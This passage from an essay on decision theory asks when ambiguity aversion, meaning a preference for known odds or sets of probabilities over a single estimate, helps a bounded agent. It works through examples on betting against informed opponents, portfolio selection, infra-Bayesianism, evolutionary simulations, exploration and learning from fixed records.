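Researchers also disagree about whether an agent with a single set of credences could be ambiguity averse. Bradley (2015) argues that a chance of getting something good can itself have diminishing value, as money does. Suppose an agent values a chance x of winning $100 at √x, and thinks the 60 balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. Gamble 1 is worth √(1/3), or 0.58, to her, and Gamble 2 is worth ½ × √(2/3), or 0.41. Gamble 4 is worth 0.82 and Gamble 3 is worth 0.79. She makes Ellsberg's choices, but her credences are coherent and she maximises the expected value of what she cares about, which includes the chances themselves.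 However, she departs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, in which doubling a small chance of a prize always doubles the value of that chance.

So Cotton-Barratt was right that a fully rational actor would not be ambiguity averse, if "fully rational" means maximising von Neumann–Morgenstern expected utility with a single probability distribution. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler reject the requirement of a single distribution, and Bradley rejects the assumption about the value of chances. Neither objection depends on the agent having limited time, memory or computing power.

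## When does ambiguity aversion serve a bounded agent better than a single estimate?

As Cotton-Barratt claimed, a bounded agent might benefit from ambiguity aversion even if a fully rational agent would not have it. Writers have proposed several benefits of avoiding unknown odds or keeping a range of probabilities instead of one number, and each holds under different conditions.

### Betting against someone who knows more

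Suppose a stranger offers the agent a bet on a ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls, and she doesn't know the mix. He names a colour, and she wins €1.10 if the ball is that colour and loses €1 otherwise. If he knows no more than she does, the bet is worth ½ × 1.10 − ½ × 1, or 5 cents. But suppose he knows the mix, every mix was equally likely, and he names the rarer colour. On average the rarer colour makes up a quarter of the balls, so the bet is worth ¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1, or −47.5 cents.

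If a share q of such offers comes from informed strangers, accepting them all is worth 0.05(1 − q) − 0.475q per bet, which is negative once q exceeds 0.05/0.525, or about 9.5%. A bet on an urn that she knows to be half red doesn't carry this risk, because the stranger knows no more about the mix than she does. Above that threshold, she therefore does better by accepting only bets with known odds, as an ambiguity-averse agent would.

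More generous terms do not remove the danger. If she would win €3, an informed stranger who always offered the bet would only break even. But he can offer it only when the colour he names makes up less than a quarter of the balls. She then wins one time in eight on average, so the bet is worth ⅛ × 3 − ⅞ × 1 = −€0.50 to her. Her average loss is 50 cents per bet for any prize of €1 or more, because he can respond to a larger prize by waiting for a more lopsided urn.

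An ideal agent would refuse the same offers because it would treat being offered them as evidence. Kadane (1992), in *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation*, used this point to defend expected utility theory against Ellsberg's example and a similar one by the economist Maurice Allais. He argued that neither is a paradox if the person assigns some probability to whoever is making the offers acting strategically.

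For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the experimenter has filled Ellsberg's urn to spoil whichever unknown-odds gamble he offers. Her credence that a bet on black will win is then 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.30, which is below the one third for red. Her credence that a bet on red or yellow will win is 0.9 × ⅔ + 0.1 × ⅓ = 0.63, which is below the two thirds for black or yellow. She therefore makes Ellsberg's choices while maximising expected utility. The contradiction disappears because her credence in black now depends on which gambles the experimenter offers.

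Kadane's sceptic needs a probability for each trick that the other person might play. A bounded agent may be unable to list the tricks or say how many offers are dishonest. That number can also depend on her behaviour, because people with inside knowledge will seek out someone known to take every bet. In the first example, refusing loses her at most 5 cents a bet on average, whereas accepting can lose her up to 47.5 cents. If she can't tell which kind of offer she has received, this difference is a good reason to refuse.

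The rule helps much less when the opponent can't choose her side of the bet. If she can pick the colour herself, she can toss a coin to decide, and she then wins half the time whatever the urn contains. The bet is therefore worth 5 cents even against someone who has counted the balls, as long as he can't change them afterwards. The rule also doesn't protect a farmer who is unsure how much rain will fall, because the weather doesn't depend on what he plants.

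### Deciding whether to think more

An agent can also use a range of probabilities to decide whether to look for a better estimate. Suppose she thinks an accident that would cause a loss of 100 has a probability between 10% and 20%, so her expected loss is between 10 and 20. If she can prevent the accident for 5, she should pay, and if the price is 30, she should not, wherever in the range the probability lies. She needs a better estimate only if the price is 15, because the right choice then depends on whether the probability is above or below 15%.

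How much more she should be willing to pay for a sharper estimate depends on how likely the different probabilities are. Suppose the probabilities are spread evenly over the range. If prevention costs 15, she expects to lose 15 whether or not she pays for it. If she learned the exact probability, she would pay only when it was above 15%. Half the time it is below 15%, and in those cases she would save 2.5 on average, so the information is worth 1.25.

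| Price of prevention | Best choice without further study | Value of learning the exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Pay | 0 |
| 12 | Pay | 0.20 |
| 15 | Either | 1.25 |
| 18 | Don't pay | 0.20 |
| 30 | Don't pay | 0 |

At a price of 15, she would get the full benefit of 1.25 from a rough study that told her only whether the probability was above or below 15%. If the study costs 2, she should skip it and choose either option. If she faces the same decision every year for ten years, the study saves her 12.5 in total, so she should do it.

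An agent who keeps only the single estimate of 15% cannot make these judgements. Her estimate would also be 15% if she had seen the accident happen in 15% of ten thousand similar cases, and then further study would be worth almost nothing. An ideal agent keeps this information because its single joint distribution covers the possible accident rates as well as the accident, so it can calculate what every study is worth. The range is a simple summary of that distribution, and it is often enough, since at prices of 5 and 30 she does not have to say how likely each part of the range is.

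She can keep a range of probabilities without adopting the maxmin rule, which compares acts by their worst-case expected utility. At a price of 18, a maxmin agent would pay for prevention because the probability might be 20%. If the probabilities are evenly spread, that agent loses 3 on average by paying. The benefit in this example comes from knowing how uncertain she is, and caution adds nothing to it.

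### Portfolios built on several priors

Investors who follow the Markowitz rule need protection from errors in their estimates of returns. Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2007) proposed an ambiguity-averse remedy in *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty*. Their investor puts a confidence interval around her estimate of each asset's average return. She then chooses the portfolio that does best when the true averages are the least favourable within those intervals.

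Suppose she can hold one risky asset and one safe one, and she estimates that the risky asset returns 4% a year more on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. A moderately risk-averse investor who trusted this estimate would put half her money in the risky asset. (This assumes she values a portfolio at its average return minus its variance, so that the best share is 0.04/(2 × 0.2²).) If the interval runs from 1% to 7%, the cautious investor acts as if the average were 1% and puts in an eighth. If her estimate is 2% and the interval runs from −1% to 5%, she stays out, because either buying the asset or betting against it could lose money on average.

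Garlappi and colleagues found that such portfolios changed less from month to month and had higher Sharpe ratios than portfolios from classical and Bayesian methods. Kellerer (2019), in *Portfolio Optimization and Ambiguity Aversion*, repeated their test on the stock market indices of eight countries. Each month from January 1980 to July 2001, the investor estimated returns from the previous 120 months and held the resulting portfolio for a month. The table gives each portfolio's average monthly return divided by its standard deviation. The parameter ε sets the width of the intervals. Short selling means selling borrowed assets.

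| Portfolio | Short selling allowed | Short selling banned |
|---|---|---|
| Markowitz rule, trusting the estimates | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| Bayes–Stein | 0.055 | 0.232 |
| Ambiguity averse, ε = 1 | 0.138 | 0.249 |
| Ambiguity averse, ε = 3 | 0.219 | 0.254 |
| Equal division | 0.221 | 0.221 |
| Lowest variance | 0.259 | 0.257 |

When short selling was allowed, both ambiguity-averse portfolios did significantly better than the Markowitz and Bayes–Stein portfolios. They also needed less trading. Each month, an investor who followed the Markowitz rule traded about twice the value of her portfolio, while one with ε = 3 traded about a fifth of it.

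However, neither did better than the lowest-variance portfolio, which ignores average returns. When the investor considers her uncertainty about all the assets together, the ambiguity-averse portfolio is a weighted average of the Markowitz portfolio and the lowest-variance one. As ε grows, the lowest-variance portfolio gets more weight. That portfolio happened to do best in this period, so more caution always helped. Kellerer also tried the methods on the German shares in the DAX 30 index. There, holding only the lowest-variance portfolio was no longer best, and the cautious method lost some of its advantage.

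The Bayes–Stein portfolio is also a weighted average of the same two portfolios. It comes from a Bayesian calculation whose single prior pulls the estimated returns towards a common value. At ε = 0.25 the two methods give nearly the same portfolio. The finance researcher Bernd Scherer therefore objected that the ambiguity-averse model adds nothing to Bayesian methods except a different weight, and that Garlappi and colleagues did not explain how to choose that weight. The choice matters a great deal, since with short selling allowed the result rises from 0.025 at ε = 0 to 0.259 as ε grows without limit.

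These portfolios are therefore good evidence against trusting noisy estimates. But they only weakly support ambiguity aversion in particular, because a Bayesian with a stronger prior could have held the same ones.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A prior helps only if it includes the truth or something close enough to it. Suppose an agent can take a sure 0.4 each round or play a machine that pays either 1 or nothing. She considers only two hypotheses, that the machine pays 80% of the time or that it pays 30% of the time, and starts out thinking them equally likely. In fact it pays 55% of the time, so she should play. She sees the machine's result every round, whether or not she plays, and updates by Bayes' rule.

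A rate of 55% fits the 30% hypothesis slightly better than the 80% one. After 100 rounds with 55 payments, the odds are about 11 to 1 in favour of 30%, and after 1,000 rounds at the same rate they are about 35 billion to 1. She takes the sure 0.4 forever, although she could average 0.55, and becomes increasingly confident that she is right.

If the machine pays at a fixed rate, she could avoid this mistake by considering every possible rate between 0% and 100%. But its payments may instead follow a pattern that depends on more things than she can keep track of, including what other agents do. A bounded agent can't have a complete description of every such world, since some of those descriptions are larger than its memory.

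In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for this situation. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. One such hypothesis is that the machine pays in at least half of all rounds, in any order. This is true here, even if the agent can't write down any hypothesis that predicts the order. The agent judges each policy by its worst case within a hypothesis, so under this one, playing the machine is worth at least 0.5 a round in the long run, which is more than 0.4. An agent that comes to accept the hypothesis therefore plays and earns 0.55.

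Oesterheld and colleagues' agents work similarly, since their hypotheses promise a reward without describing how the world will produce it. In both theories, the agent looks at the worst case because that is all an incomplete hypothesis can guarantee, so it doesn't have to dislike unknown odds to do this.

Infra-Bayesianism also keeps the agent's choices consistent with its original plan as it learns, whereas a maxmin agent may abandon its plan. Kosoy and Appel's update rule does this by keeping track of what the agent would have received in the cases it has ruled out.

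This is a strong reason for a bounded agent to use sets of probabilities, because it does not depend on an opponent or a bad choice of prior. But the guarantee is only as strong as the hypothesis. An agent that knew only that "the machine pays in at least a tenth of all rounds", which is also true, would take the 0.4. Someone also has to supply partial hypotheses that are true and useful, and finding the worst case in a large set can take more computation than working with a single distribution.

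### An evolutionary contest

Whether ambiguity aversion helps an agent may also depend on how many other agents have it. Galeazzi and Rich (2025), in *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, simulated natural selection among agents with different decision rules. They filled a grid of 400 cells with randomly generated decision problems and placed an agent in half of the cells. Each problem came with a set of probability distributions representing what the agents had been able to learn about it.

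The agents differed in how they used this set. Some followed the maxmin rule. Regret minimisers calculated how far each act's average payoff fell below that of the best act under each distribution, and chose the act whose largest shortfall was smallest. Expected-utility maximisers drew one distribution at random from the set and treated it as correct. Other agents chose acts at random, and the games also included altruists, who maximised the expected total payoff for both players.

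After every 50 rounds, the simulation replaced the 10% of agents with the lowest payoffs. The new agents were more likely to belong to types that had earned more in total. Galeazzi and Rich ran each version of the simulation 100 times, for up to 500 generations.

| Problem | Usual winners |
|---|---|
| Single-agent decisions, 3 acts | Regret minimisers |
| Single-agent decisions, 5 or 7 acts | Expected-utility maximisers |
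| Games of all kinds, 3 acts | No clear winner |
| Games of all kinds, 7 acts | Expected-utility maximisers |
| Coordination games, 3, 5 or 7 acts | Maxmin agents or regret minimisers |

In coordination games, where the best reply to any act is the same act, the maxmin agents or the regret minimisers took over the population every time. These ambiguity-sensitive agents all had the same set of probabilities, while each expected-utility maximiser had its own random draw. Galeazzi and Rich tested whether this difference explained the result. The results barely changed when they gave every ambiguity-sensitive agent a slightly different set. When they gave all the expected-utility maximisers the same draw for each game, these agents matched one another's choices but still rarely survived.

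Expected-utility maximisers did worse partly because they often coordinated on a worse outcome. Suppose two players earn 11, 12 or 13 each by both choosing the first, second or third act, and much less if their choices differ. In one such game from the paper, agents who knew nothing about the other player's choice would pick the second act under maxmin and the third under regret minimisation. If a random draw made the first act look popular to an expected-utility maximiser, it and its fellows would pick that act and earn 11 each. Maxmin and regret-minimising agents also tend to make the same choices in many games, so they earn more when they meet each other.

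Caution can lead to a worse outcome. In the Stag Hunt, two players get 3 each if both hunt a stag. A player who hunts hares gets 2 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Maxmin agents and regret minimisers who know nothing about each other both hunt hares. In a population of mostly such agents, hunting hares is the best reply, but everyone would be better off if they all hunted stags.

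The expected-utility maximisers were also a weak comparison, because they picked one distribution at random from their set when it would have been more sensible to average them. Suppose a black-market deal gains the agent 1 if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails, and the probability of success is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. An agent who uses the average, 0.7, makes the deal and gains 0.10 on average. One who picks a probability at random makes the deal only when that probability is above two thirds, which happens 58% of the time, and so gains 0.058 on average. A maxmin agent refuses and gains nothing. The simulations included no agents that averaged, so they do not show that ambiguity-sensitive rules beat a good single estimate, even in coordination games. In the single-agent problems, where the researchers drew the true distribution from the set, averaging would probably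 have widened the expected-utility maximisers' lead.

Galeazzi and Rich acknowledge that the outcome depends on which types are present and how they form their beliefs. They left a second kind of regret minimiser out of the games because those agents nearly always acted like the maxmin agents, and the two would have supported each other unfairly. Unlike real players, the agents also never learned from experience how others behave.

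### Trying the unknown option

If an agent can learn by trying things, avoiding unfamiliar options can be a serious mistake. Suppose she will make the same choice ten times. One option pays 5 every time. The other pays either 10 every time or nothing every time, and she doesn't know which. If she never tries the second option, she gets 50. If she tries it first and it pays, she can stay with it and get 100. If it pays nothing, she can switch to the first option and get 45.

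Trying the option is better on average if the chance that it pays is above one in eleven. If the chance is one half, an agent who tries it expects 72.5. But a maxmin agent who cannot rule out that the option pays nothing compares a worst case of 45 with a sure 50, so she never tries it and never learns whether it pays. Over a hundred rounds, she gives up a possible gain of 500 to avoid a possible loss of 5.

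Many successful methods for problems of this kind do the opposite of maxmin and give the less familiar option a bonus. One common rule is to choose the option with the highest plausible average payoff, given the results so far. The agent keeps earning if that option is good and soon finds out if it is bad. The rule fails when a single trial can be fatal, because the agent may not survive to switch back.

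Some ambiguity-sensitive rules avoid this fault. An agent who minimises her largest possible regret would try the option, because she could forgo 50 by not trying it but at most 5 by trying it.

### Learning from a fixed record

Sometimes an agent has to choose from records she cannot add to, as when a doctor picks a treatment using old case files. A bonus for unfamiliar options makes little sense here, since what she learns from trying one comes too late to help with the choice. Taking the estimates at face value is also dangerous, because of the optimiser's curse.

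Suppose one treatment has a long record and is worth exactly 0. Others have short records, so the estimate for each is right on average but has a standard error of 1. One doctor picks the treatment with the highest estimate. A cautious doctor subtracts two standard errors from each estimate before picking the highest. The table shows each doctor's average result when the treatments with short records are all worth −1 and when they are all worth 1.

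| Rarely tried treatments | Their true value | Trusting the estimates | Subtracting two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | −1 | −0.82 | −0.01 |
| Ten | 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| One | −1 | −0.16 | −0.001 |
| One | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

With ten rarely tried treatments, caution prevents a loss of about 0.81 if they are bad and gives up a gain of 0.18 if they are good. With one such treatment, it prevents a loss of 0.16 but gives up a gain of 0.68. Caution is therefore most useful when there are many poorly tested options, and it may do harm when there are few.

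Computer scientists have studied the same question for programs that learn from a fixed set of data. Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang proved in 2021 that a method that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty can learn efficiently. How far it falls short of the best policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, so the data do not have to cover all the alternatives.

In the same year, Chenjun Xiao and colleagues showed that this does not make caution the best approach everywhere. They considered a single choice among a fixed number of options and compared methods that add a bonus for uncertainty, subtract a penalty or do neither. The three kinds of method have equally good worst-case performance over all possible problems, up to a constant factor. No method is best on every problem either, since any method that does as well as possible on one does far worse than necessary on another.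 They could justify caution only by changing the standard to give less weight to a method's losses on problems where the value of the best option is hard to predict.

### How wide should the set be?

The maxmin rule is useless when the set of probabilities is too large. In the accident example, with a range from 10% to 20%, she will pay up to 20 for prevention. If she allows every probability from 0% to 100%, she will pay up to 100, even for protection against an accident nobody has ever seen.

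A very large set can also leave her unable to choose. Suppose two medicines might each be fatal, and she has good but inconclusive evidence that the first is much safer. If, for each medicine, her set includes a probability of 1 that it will kill her, both have the same worst case, and the rule gives her no reason to prefer the first. Her evidence can affect her choice only if it leads her to exclude some probabilities from the set.

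Investors face a milder form of the problem. In a second test by Garlappi and colleagues, the investor was unsure about both individual returns and a standard model of the market. According to Kellerer, a little ambiguity improved the results, but a lot made the ambiguity-averse portfolio worse.

Evidence can shrink the set of possible distributions over time, though not always to a single one. As Kellerer reports, Massimo Marinacci showed in 2002 that someone who repeatedly draws balls from the same urn, putting each one back, eventually learns the mix. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2007 that ambiguity may last forever if the agent is unsure how to interpret the evidence. For instance, a person who draws from a different urn each time may never know how much she can infer about the next urn from the last.

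### A Bayesian with crude suspicions

A fair comparison should set ambiguity aversion against a bounded agent who keeps a single set of credences but allows roughly for informed opponents and errors of estimation, not only one who ignores them. She might assume, for example, that one offer in ten comes from someone who knows what is in the urn. The table shows how large the true share of informed offers has to be before refusing is the better policy.

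| Prize for a €1 stake | If informed strangers always make an offer | If they make one only when it favours them |
|---|---|---|
| €1.10 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| €1.50 | 40% | 33% |
| €2.00 | 67% | 50% |

With a fixed 10% suspicion that the stranger is informed, the crude Bayesian refuses the bet at €1.10 and accepts it at €1.50 and €2. Someone who refuses all unknown odds turns down all three. If one offer in ten does come from an informed stranger, and informed strangers offer only bets that favour them, the crude Bayesian gains an average of 17.5 cents on each bet at €1.50, which the other agent gives up. Her 10% estimate does not have to be accurate, since any estimate below a third would lead her to the same choice at €1.50.

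Rough credences help in the other examples too. The doctor may suspect that the ten rarely tried treatments are all good or all bad, perhaps because they share an ingredient. She can then average the ten estimates and use a new treatment only if the average is above 0, a rule that is right more than 99.9% of the time. If good and bad are equally likely, she gains almost 0.50 on average, compared with 0.40 for the cautious doctor and 0.09 for the one who trusts the highest estimate. In the ten-round choice, even a Bayesian who gave the unknown option a 10% chance of paying would expect 50.5 from trying it, just above the sure 50.

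Such an agent has to know which danger to allow for. If she assumes a 10% chance that a person offering a bet has noticed she accepts at €1.50, that is no help when most of the people offering bets have noticed. Changing the probabilities of her two hypotheses about the machine would not have saved the other agent, because both hypotheses were wrong. She needed to consider that the truth might be something else, and one way to do that without describing every alternative is to use a range of rates with a cautious decision rule.
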